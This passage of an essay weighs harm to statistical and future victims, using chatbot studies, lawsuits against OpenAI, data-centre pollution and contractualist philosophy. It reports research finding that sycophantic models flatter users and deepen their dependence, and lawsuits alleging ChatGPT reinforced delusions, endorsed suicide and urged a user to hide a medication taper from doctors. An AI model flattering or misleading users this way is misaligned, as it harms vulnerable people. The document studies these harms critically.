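Randomised experiments can supply the comparison that OpenAI's prevalence figures lack. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. However, participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have chatted more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with going without.

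In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, they found no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. This is some evidence against a large average effect from light use, but almost no evidence about rare injuries. Even if nobody in a group of about 90 suffered a particular serious harm, its true frequency could still be as high as 1 in 30.

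*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on the sycophancy problem OpenAI ran into. It reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

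Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions soon after a conversation, which may differ from what they later did. Still, people rated the more harmful model higher, so collecting more ratings would have made a firm more confident in the worse model. Some of the harm would also fall on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used a chatbot and whom no user survey would reach.

### Models that cannot be recalled

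OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on computers the company controlled. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, alter them and run the result privately. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to withdraw access and the difficulty of monitoring use among the features that distinguish these models.

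Suppose the chatbot firm learns after one year that its new version causes injuries. If it runs the model itself and use is steady, it can switch the model off and prevent about 333 of the 500 extra injuries. If it has published the weights, it gave up full control when it did so. It can release a safer version and ask people to use it, but it can't make them.

The future users of an open model are also harder to identify, even after they start using it. The $5 tax in the chatbot example depends on a count of users, and nobody has one for a model that runs on private machines. Downloads are a poor substitute because one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. An injured user may not know which model they were using or who had modified it, so the harm may be impossible to trace.

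Some of this may be worth accepting, because outside researchers can examine an open model closely and users can run it without handing their conversations to a company. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the relevant question is how much risk an open model adds beyond closed models and other technology such as web search. They found too little research to answer it for many kinds of misuse. But losing the option to withdraw a model is itself a harm to people who can't be identified when it is released. It matters most for small risks that no trial would have revealed beforehand.

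### Lawsuits against OpenAI

A statistical victim becomes a named claimant when someone links a particular injury to the product. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, tried to do this when they sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduced a summary of eight such suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In February 2026, a California court grouped Raine v. OpenAI with eleven other cases for joint handling. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026).

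Nobody in the chatbot example can show that their injury was one of the 500 extra ones. Real chatbot users sometimes leave better evidence, because the conversation survives. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, alleged that GPT-4o had drawn up a day-by-day schedule for stopping her medicine and had at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* reported that *New York Times* journalists had reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen without such advice, so the record does not establish whether the alleged advice caused her death. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, OpenAI replied that newer models are better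 at recognising urgent situations, and no court had yet ruled on the claims.

Other claimants were never users, or at least are not suing as users. A man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and each estate sued. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because of the mother's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in April 2026 the judge let both continue, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death was a different question from whether it caused the son's. He decided neither question.

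In September 2026, thirty people who had been present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed complaints against OpenAI. Families of other victims had already filed seven. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for gun violence eight months before the shooting. The company closed the account but did not alert the police, and the plaintiffs say that it should have. OpenAI disputes their description of how it made that decision and has argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the first seven cases. When OpenAI made the decision, nobody could have named the people who would be hurt. Terms of service could not have obtained their consent either, because they were harmed by what someone else did after using the product.

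By early September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and deaths, as Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). That number cannot be used to estimate how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some of the allegations may fail and most harmed people probably never sue. Families who find a long and alarming chat history are far more likely to sue than people who took poor tax advice or gradually lost touch with friends.

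State governments can bring claims without waiting for each victim to sue. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Florida had already filed a similar suit in June. Texas followed later in October. It is seeking restrictions on ChatGPT as well as penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). Restrictions would directly protect children who have not yet opened an account, while damages paid to existing victims would protect them only indirectly. Private cases were still accumulating at the end of October, when Wan's case joined Raine's and the others before a single judge in San Francisco.

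### Air pollution from data centres

The power plants and backup diesel generators that supply data centres release fine particles, as well as gases that form more particles as they drift. This pollution slightly raises the death rate over a large area, among people who may never have used AI and have no chat history to offer as evidence in court. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect for the United States in *Health-Informed Computing*, first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*.

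If data centres used 5 percent of a region's electricity, the researchers attributed to them 5 percent of the pollution from that region's power plants. They added emissions from the generators, assuming that these emit a tenth of what their permits allow. They then entered the totals into COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency that estimates how pollution spreads between counties and how much illness it causes. COBRA's lower estimate assumes that each extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises the death rate by about 0.6 percent, and its higher estimate assumes about 1.1 percent. The model then assigns a dollar value to each death and illness.

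| Year | Estimated deaths (range) | Health cost (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 (320–546) | $6.7 billion ($5.0–8.3 billion) |
| 2028, slow growth in electricity use | 705 (529–880) | $11.7 billion ($8.9–14.4 billion) |
| 2028, fast growth in electricity use | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $20.9 billion ($16.0–25.9 billion) |

The fast-growth scenario also includes about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. In 2023, data centres accounted for about 1.3 percent of the health cost of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings, but the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average.

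The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges, which largely reflect the choice between COBRA's two death-rate estimates. COBRA's projections of background emissions include only regulations in force by May 2018. Han and colleagues call COBRA a screening tool and warn against attributing any individual's illness to data centres. Nobody could check the total by counting deaths, because about 3 million people die in the United States each year and chance alone would make that number vary by more than 1,700, about four times the estimate for 2023.

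Han and colleagues attributed 13 to 19 deaths and $220–300 million in health costs a year to the backup generators in Virginia. Masley, in *A crash course on US air pollution*, found this implausible, partly because it would cancel out at least a fifth of the tax revenue that data centres bring to the two Virginia counties with the most of them. That comparison doesn't test the estimate, since an industry can pay a lot of tax and also do a lot of damage. However, the estimate assumes that the generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow. They emitted about 7 percent in 2023, which would lower the cost to roughly $150–210 million.

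Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated a larger total of about $25 billion, with a range of $10–33 billion. His figure covers about 2,800 data centres in 2025 and includes greenhouse gases, which Han and colleagues left out, so the two totals do not conflict. In a preliminary comparison, he judged the damage from AI's energy use to be small relative to AI's potential productivity gains. Even if he is right, some of the damage could be worth preventing, and the people who breathe the pollution may receive little of the gain.

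This harm is very diffuse, but a price can still influence the decision. Han and colleagues simulated a technology company that considered the health cost of electricity when dividing work among its 13 data-centre locations. The company didn't need to know who would fall ill. It used estimates of the health cost for each place and time from the data provider WattTime, which covered only deaths. The estimated health cost fell by about a quarter, from $393 million to $294 million a year, while spending on electricity fell by 3 percent and carbon emissions by 2 percent. The simulation let each site use up to 1.5 times its usual electricity, and a real company might have less room to move work around.

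Electricity bills are a simpler case, because the people who pay them can at least see the increase. Faivre and Cen report that an Ohio utility told households to expect a rise of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's regulators now require large data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, so that other customers are less likely to pay for power lines that nobody needs.

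For pollution, the result can depend on which victims a regulator counts. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to study the turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The turbines are in Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide levels around them were about 50% higher than in the two previous years, the most anomalous increase among 656 urban locations. About 116,000 people live in the most affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee.

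The satellites measured the gas, but the estimate of deaths comes from models of the particles that form as the turbines' emissions travel. The main model estimated 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million, half of them more than about 150 kilometres from the turbines. Using a more recent study of how particles affect death rates would raise the estimate to 8.5. The main model placed 82 percent of the deaths outside Mississippi, and a second model about 97 percent.

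Nearly all of the damage comes from turbines without a catalytic filter, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Mississippi did not require the filter because it classed the turbines as temporary, meaning they should stay at the site for less than a year. Qiang and colleagues calculated that fitting the filter to a new turbine would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years. If a regulator counts only one temporary stay, or only the damage within Mississippi, the filter costs more than it saves. The chatbot firm makes the same mistake when it counts only its present users. For the turbines, the remedy would be an emission standard that applies to each turbine wherever it moves, so that it also protects people who live near the next site.

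## Moral complaints from statistical victims and from people slightly harmed

The turbines at Colossus 2 may kill about four people a year, and nobody will ever know which four. Philosophers disagree about whether harming such statistical victims wrongs anyone. To wrong someone is to treat a particular person in a way that gives them a justified complaint, and an act can have bad results without wronging anybody. A regulator can require a filter without deciding whether the operator wrongs anyone.

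### Identified and statistical lives

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives, those of known people who need help now, from statistical lives, those of people whose identity the decision-maker does not know. Żuradzki (2018) recounts Schelling's example in *The normative significance of identifiability*. A six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and strangers overwhelm the post office with coins for her. But if they hear that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more preventable deaths, few of them give money.

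Experiments partly confirm this. Small and Loewenstein found in 2003 that people gave more to a beneficiary the experimenters had already picked than to one the experimenters would pick later. The participants knew they would never learn anything else about the person, so sympathy with a face or a story cannot explain the difference. Żuradzki cautions that the psychological mechanism is still unclear. There is less evidence about harming people, but people seem less willing to accept a policy when it harms identified individuals.

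These findings describe what people do, but whether they are right to do it depends partly on what a moral complaint is and who can have one.

### Why contractualists need a complaint from someone

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can reject a principle because of what it would do to them personally, but not because everyone's losses add up to a large total. Contractualists therefore compare individuals' complaints one at a time and look for the principle that leaves the strongest complaint against it as weak as possible.

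In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. A rescuer can help him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the rescuer should help Jones however many people are watching. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, connects this refusal to add up small complaints with the separateness of persons. Each viewer only misses part of a match, and no single person suffers the combined loss of all the viewers.

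A corrective tax depends only on the total cost, so it is the same whether $500 million consists of 500 large losses or 100 million small ones. The difference is crucial to a contractualist. The chatbot release fits both descriptions, because every user bears a $5 risk and about 500 suffer the injury. Ex ante contractualists compare complaints about people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists compare complaints about the outcomes themselves.

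### Frick's argument from a single person

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended the ex ante view with a story about a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.
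- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already name.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) illustrates Frick's argument with one of the children, Ann. If a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. Since the same is true of every other child, Frick concluded that Vaccine 2 is justifiable to all of them, including those who will die. Vaccine 3 would also result in about 1,000 deaths, but nobody could tell the named children that it was in their interest. Frick therefore ranked Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last.

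Suppose the new chatbot also gives each user a benefit worth $8 beyond the price they pay. After the $5 risk is subtracted, each user has an expected gain of $3. The firm could tell any user, "When we decided, this was a good bet for you." It could say the same to the 60 million people who have not yet signed up, because it can know their prospects without their names. On the ex ante view, the release wrongs nobody, even though 500 people suffer serious injuries.

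This justification requires everyone to gain, so it does not cover people who breathe a data centre's exhaust but never use its services. It also requires people to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Scharding (2020) objected that attitudes to risk vary within a population, so some people could reasonably reject a threshold that suits others. A user who would demand $15 to accept the chatbot's risk is worse off with an $8 benefit, even if the average user is better off.

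On the ex ante view, a release can be permissible even when users gain nothing from it. Suppose the firm's $300 million gain is split equally among a million shareholders. Cancelling the release costs each shareholder $300, while going ahead costs each user $5 in expectation. If only the strongest complaint counts, the release is permissible, even though its total cost exceeds its total gain by $200 million. A contractualist might reply that putting someone in danger needs a stronger justification than denying someone a profit. That would strengthen the users' complaints, but the contractualist would still have to explain why a danger with an expected cost of $5 outweighs a loss of $300.

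### When ignorance makes a harm acceptable

An ex post contractualist can argue that the children would accept Vaccine 2 only because they lack information. If a guardian knew which children were going to die, he would object on their behalf. Rüger uses a similar thought against Frick. Suppose doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom Vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure has erased the names. Each child now has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed, as with Vaccine 2, so Frick must allow the vaccine. If a technician recovers the names, Frick must forbid it, even though the same children would die either way.

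In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and you must choose which he shoots at. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. If he shoots at the 25 made of heavy glass, he will disfigure the people inside and reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist who can see Zeta must save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. But if the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which, each hostage can expect a life worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary glass and about 9.52 if he shoots at the heavy glass. The ex ante view then requires you to let one person die, apparently only because you cannot see who it is.

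This reasoning would reward a company for ignorance. A chatbot firm that never looked for the users most at risk could say that the release was a good bet for everyone. Frick limits this problem in a related case, where he allows a vaccine if a test to identify the doomed children would be very expensive, because there are justifiable limits to what anyone must spend on finding out. This implies that a firm could not use its ignorance to justify the release if it could have identified its vulnerable users cheaply.

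### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante view without making ignorance an excuse. In cases he adapts from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, the government must stop a deadly comet by one of two methods. The first will destroy Bob Johnson's leg, and the second will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. In one version, the second method releases a dust that is fatal only to a person with a certain genetic predisposition. That person already exists and is certain to die, so Steuwer gives them a full complaint against death, which outweighs Bob's complaint. In another, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random. Nobody faces more than a 1 in 40 million risk before the wheel spins, so Steuwer would let it spin and save Bob's leg.

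Steuwer calls the person with the predisposition doomed and the wheel's victim luckless. A luckless person had a real chance of escaping, which weakens their complaint. He supports the distinction with a story, possibly untrue, about an Allied air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived his missions. The commanders could have doubled the survival rate by sending half the pilots on one-way flights with heavier bombs and too little fuel to return, but they refused.

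If this is right, the moral status of the chatbot release depends on how it causes injuries. If it harms users who have an existing medical vulnerability, they are doomed and have strong complaints, even if nobody can name them. If injuries depend on chance events during use, the victims are luckless and have weaker complaints. A vulnerable person with an account today may be certain to suffer the injury, but whether a vulnerable future user ever signs up may still depend on chance. The future user would then have a weaker complaint about the same injury.

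The philosopher Caspar Hare pointed to another problem with luckless victims. If the government never spins the wheel, there is no fact about whom it would have killed. If Bob asked who was saved by the loss of his leg, no one could find out. Żuradzki thinks many real decisions are like this. After mass vaccination, for example, there may be no fact about who would have died without it. A chatbot firm that cancelled its release would also be unable to name anyone it had spared, even with perfect records.

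This may not matter morally. Otsuka replies that if the wheel spins, the victim will be an actual person, and the government knows this in advance. Żuradzki also finds the arguments for favouring identified people unconvincing. Still, the missing fact makes it hard to say who, before the decision, has the complaint to weigh against Bob's.

### The ex post view and the size of the population

Suikkanen writes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the ex post view. Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick. On the ex post view, the decider looks ahead to the injured person and gives that person's complaint its full weight. The chance that the chatbot release injures nobody is about 1 in 10²¹⁷, so someone will almost certainly suffer a $1 million injury in order for other people to have an $8 benefit. That person could reasonably reject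 the release.

The same reasoning seems to forbid air travel, major construction and most vaccination programmes, because each will almost certainly kill someone. An ex post contractualist could answer that people who expect to gain from such activities would withdraw their complaints. *The Luckless and the Doomed* also argues that ex post contractualism remains viable despite criticism.

Steuwer thinks the ex post view has a deeper problem, which he illustrates with a pollutant in California's groundwater that will make every resident lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but give each of the 40 million residents an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. If the state government uses the chemical, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person will die, so its use may be wrong on the ex post view. If Santa Barbara County uses it for its 450,000 residents, the chance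 is about 1 percent, so its use may be permissible. Every county could do the same, and each resident would then face the same risk as if the state had acted. Steuwer finds no one who would be wronged by the state but not by the counties.

Francis (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, using a lottery. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and anyone who holds the winning ticket will die. You can stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. There is a 99 percent chance that someone will die, so an ex post contractualist would stop the lottery. But if Bill were the only person with a ticket, it would be reasonable to save the fingers, since his risk is smaller than many that people accept when they drive. Bill's risk is the same in both cases. If his complaint is stronger in the larger lottery,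 it is because other people are in danger too, but contractualists are supposed to assess complaints one by one.

### Eight hundred strangers or one known man

Francis also rejects the usual ex ante view. In his example, a lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either all 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 risk, so on that view Ted has by far the strongest complaint. Francis finds it absurd to save Ted. Steuwer is willing to accept similar results, but he would abandon contractualist reasoning if there were enough victims, just as most opponents of torture would allow it to avert a catastrophe.

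Frick holds that complaints are only one part of morality, and that there are also reasons to improve people's lives, whoever they turn out to be. On this view, cancelling a harmful release could be right even though releasing it would wrong nobody. Francis replies that these extra reasons need limits, or else enough prevented headaches would outweigh a death. If Frick can specify those limits, they may settle the case without appeal to complaints.

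Francis's solution is a form of partial aggregation, the view that many lesser harms can together outweigh a grave one, but that trivial harms cannot, however many there are. He argues that a tiny risk of death should count as serious because of what it threatens, while missing a football match should not. The risks to the New Yorkers then add up to 800 deaths and outweigh Ted's. In the chatbot example, the users' risks would add up to 500 serious injuries, although no user can expect to be injured.

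### Zameska's Gun and Box

In the cases so far, the decider could count on everyone at risk existing. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, drops that assumption. Suppose you must do one of two things. In Gun, you point a revolver at a person and pull the trigger once, with a bullet in one of its six chambers. In Box, you destroy an opaque box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a person. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one sixth.

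Steuwer's principle of Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss implies that you may choose either. Zameska, who argues within the ex post view, rejects this principle. Contractualists represent the people an act affects by their standpoints, such as "the person in the box". A standpoint is definite if we are certain that at least one actual person occupies it, and indefinite if we are not. For Zameska, standpoints are only a way of thinking about real people whose identity we don't know, and a standpoint that no one occupies gives nobody a complaint.

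If someone is in the box, that person and the person in front of you have equally strong complaints, so either choice is justifiable. If the box is empty, destroying it harms no one, but you could not justify firing at the person in front of you for the sake of someone who isn't there. Zameska concludes that you must destroy the box, because doing so is justifiable whether or not anyone is inside, while firing the gun is justifiable only if someone is.

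The argument for this priority still seems to support destroying the box if it had a 1 in 6 chance of containing 100 people, even though doing so would kill about 17 people on average. Zameska attributes this result to the fact that contractualism does not add up complaints, and grants that some readers will see the result as a reason to reject contractualism.

The release can be expected to injure 300 future users, and the chance that luck alone spares every user is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. Unlike the person in the box, who may not exist, someone will almost certainly occupy the standpoint of "a future user whom the release injures", although nobody can say who. Zameska makes the same point about debates over statistical lives, where philosophers usually guarantee that someone occupies the standpoint by stipulating that the deaths will occur.

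Even a small chance that there will be no future users could cause trouble. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the firm goes bankrupt before anyone new signs up. Strictly speaking, the future users' standpoint is then indefinite, and their complaints would lose to otherwise equal complaints from present users. Zameska tentatively suggests reducing a complaint in proportion to the chance that nobody is there to make it. Future users' complaints would then lose only 1 percent of their weight, which seems much more reasonable than losing every tie.

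A harder problem is how to describe the people involved. In the trial with 100,000 users, there is about a 39 percent chance that the new version causes any extra injuries. "Someone whom the trial injures" is therefore an indefinite standpoint, but each of the 100,000 participants has a definite one. Box can be redescribed in the same way. If someone chose a candidate in advance and then rolled a die to decide whether to put him inside, "the candidate" certainly exists. Zameska's argument needs a reason to use one description rather than another. It is more convincing when the person may never exist under any description, as with the residents of a town that may or may not stand above buried waste in two hundred years.

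### Curran on people in the far future

Longtermists hold that improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do, largely because so many people may live then. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) argues that this view conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up small claims. Her argument depends on how uncertain it is that anything done today will help future people. According to a summary of her paper, she does not count their lives for less.

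Suppose (the figures are invented) that a government can either save one person now or reduce by one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten billion people in the distant future. The second option saves 10,000 lives in expectation. But each future person gains only a one in a million chance of rescue, which is a very weak claim on the ex ante view. Claims are little stronger on the ex post view, because there is a 999,999 in a million chance that the money helps nobody. Curran concludes that efforts to prevent catastrophes typically generate extremely weak claims on both views.

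This reasoning does not apply to future chatbot users. Their risks are largely independent, so the firm can be virtually certain that it will injure some of them, whereas in the catastrophe everyone lives or dies together. Steuwer makes the same contrast with a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. Like the roulette wheel, the gas causes one expected death, but even the worst-off Californian has only a tiny chance of dying. An ex post contractualist who gives the wheel's unknown victim a strong complaint therefore has no such complaint to cite against the gas. People living above leaking waste are more like the chatbot users if the leak is nearly certain and the town is likely to exist when it happens.

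Francis gives the best reply to Curran on her own terms. He imagines that you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or protect eight million New Yorkers from a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them will die. Protecting New York saves 800 lives on average, and he argues that it is the right choice even though it will probably save nobody. If he is right, the claims of people in the distant future can also add up, provided the risk estimate is trustworthy.

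Other replies give up the assumption that claims decide everything. Someone who follows Frick could say that the future people have weak claims but there are still strong reasons to protect them. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes contractualism as largely incompatible with longtermism. Readers committed to either view may take this as an objection to the other. *Longtermism and aggregation*, the published version of her argument, presents the conflict in terms of doubts about aggregation that many non-contractualists share.

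### Harms too small to notice

A 1 in 200,000 risk is a small chance of a large harm. Other acts are certain to contribute to a harm, but each contributes too little for any victim to feel. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers used to turn a dial a thousand times on his own victim, who could not feel any single turn but ended the day in severe pain. Each torturer now presses a button that turns the dial once on each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and argued that each still acts wrongly, because together they cause severe pain.

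Contractualists can explain this easily. They ask whether anyone could reject a principle, and a principle that let everyone press the button would leave each victim in agony, so it does not matter that no victim can complain about a single turn. The explanation works because each victim suffers a great deal in total. If a thousand companies together waste one minute of each person's time, nobody has more than a trivial complaint, even about all the companies combined. A billion people would lose about 1,900 years, but a contractualist could not weigh that total against one serious injury.

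The case is harder for a consequentialist, who judges each act by its results. If one turn of the dial makes no difference, there seems to be no reason not to turn it. Shelly Kagan answered this in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) with an example about buying chicken. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more bird raised. Kagan thought the same reasoning covered the torturers. If the victim feels worse at the end than at the beginning, some turn must change how he feels, and any given turn might be that one.

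Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such turn. "Severe pain" is vague, like "heap", and a heap can disappear one grain at a time without any single grain making the difference. She also questioned whether expected effects always give people enough reason to act when a threshold does exist. Mark Budolfson objected that real thresholds may be much less sensitive than Kagan's, because waste and spare stock in supply chains absorb small changes in demand. If a purchase has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, its expected effect is one four-hundredth of a chicken, even though the average customer accounts for a whole chicken.

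Budolfson's objection matters for corrective taxes, which should reflect the harm an extra act causes rather than its share of the total. Suppose a reader stops believing genuine health warnings after seeing 1,000 false ones, at a cost to her of $1,000. If a company posts one false warning, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that ends her trust, the expected cost is $1. If she has already lost her trust, another false warning costs her nothing, so a $1 tax would be too high. Air pollution is easier to handle if there is no such threshold, an assumption made in COBRA, because even a small generator then has an expected effect of its own.

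### What a consequentialist says, and what it costs

An act consequentialist who adds up everyone's gains and losses does not need to know who has a complaint, because the victims' names do not affect the total. Identified and statistical victims count equally, and so do present and future ones. They would therefore be indifferent between Gun and Box, would save the 800 New Yorkers, and would protect the distant future if the expected benefit were large enough.

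The table compares this approach with the simplest forms of the ex ante and ex post views, in which only the strongest complaint counts. In every version, the release injures 500 people and the firm gains $300 million.

| Version of the release | Adding up gains and losses | Ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user gains $8, and chance determines who gets injured | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
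| Each user gains $8, and the firm knows which 500 users it will injure | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Users gain nothing, and a million shareholders gain $300 each | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |

Adding up gains and costs seems to give the best answer when users gain nothing, since it stops a release that does more harm than good. It is much harder to accept when the firm knows who the victims will be. The firm would knowingly injure all 500 people on a list to give each of the others an $8 improvement. The total gain would still exceed the total cost by $600 million, so a strict consequentialist would go ahead unless the firm could protect or exclude the people on the list.

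The same method could justify leaving Jones on the floor of the transmitter room if enough people were watching the match. In Rüger's story, it would justify Zeta's death even when everyone can see her, because 25 losses of 0.5 add up to 12.5, which is more than the 10 assigned to her death. Consequentialists can resist some of these results by giving extra weight to the worst off, but if that weight is finite, enough small gains will still outweigh one person's life.

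## People whose existence depends on the decision

The 500 people the chatbot release injures would have stayed healthy without it, even if nobody can tell who they are. Other decisions harm people who would never have lived if the decision had gone the other way. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining what, if anything, is wrong with such a decision.

### The nuclear technician and the Risky Policy

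Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, compared two invented catastrophes. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumed that the same people would have been born either way, so they would have escaped harm if the technician had done his job. It makes no moral difference that they were unborn when he skipped the check, just as someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

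In the second case, a community chooses between two energy policies that are both completely safe for at least two centuries. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time but creates dangers afterwards. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a similar catastrophe kills and injures thousands. There seems to be an obvious objection to this choice, but the following argument threatens to remove it:

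1. Who a child is depends on when the parents conceive. If your mother had conceived a month later, the child would have grown from different cells and would not have been you.
2. The two policies lead to different marriages and different dates of conception, and the differences spread with each generation. After two centuries, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.
3. The victims of the catastrophe would therefore never have lived under the Safe Policy.
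4. Their lives as a whole are worth living, despite the catastrophe, so the Risky Policy is not worse for them than the alternative.
5. It is not worse for anyone else who ever lives, since the earlier generations gain from it.
6. A choice cannot be wrong if the people making it know that it will be worse for no one.

Small events can change who is born. Parfit noted that a miners' strike in 1974 ended British television broadcasts an hour early each night and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He accepted all of the argument except its last premise, which he called "Wrongs Require Victims". He was sure that there was some objection to the Risky Policy, and was inclined to think it as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness.

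The contrast between the two cases may also be less sharp than Parfit assumed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. If checking the tank had made the technician get home late, it might have changed one conception, then others, and after two centuries perhaps everyone's. It would be strange if this excused him, which gives some support to Parfit's view that identity makes no moral difference.

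### When the bearer appears but cannot complain

A future user is absent only until they sign up. A victim of the Risky Policy may also appear later, prove that the leak caused their illness and trace the leak to a recorded vote. But they still could not say that a different vote would have left them better off, because they would not have existed. If damages are supposed to put claimants where they would have been without the wrong, there seems to be nothing to pay.

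Asking such a person for a valuation is also hard. They could say how much they would pay to clean up the leak. But they might well put a negative value on the community having chosen the Safe Policy, since that choice would have prevented their existence. A living representative who bargained for future people would have a similar difficulty, because the outcome of the bargain would determine who those people were.

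The English High Court has faced a small version of this problem. Evie Toombes, who was born with a disability, sued her mother's doctor, Philip Mitchell, over the advice he gave before her mother conceived. With proper advice, her mother would have delayed conception by some weeks to take more folic acid. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of Note*, the court accepted that the delay would have produced a genetically different child, who would probably have been healthy, but it still ruled in Toombes's favour in December 2021.

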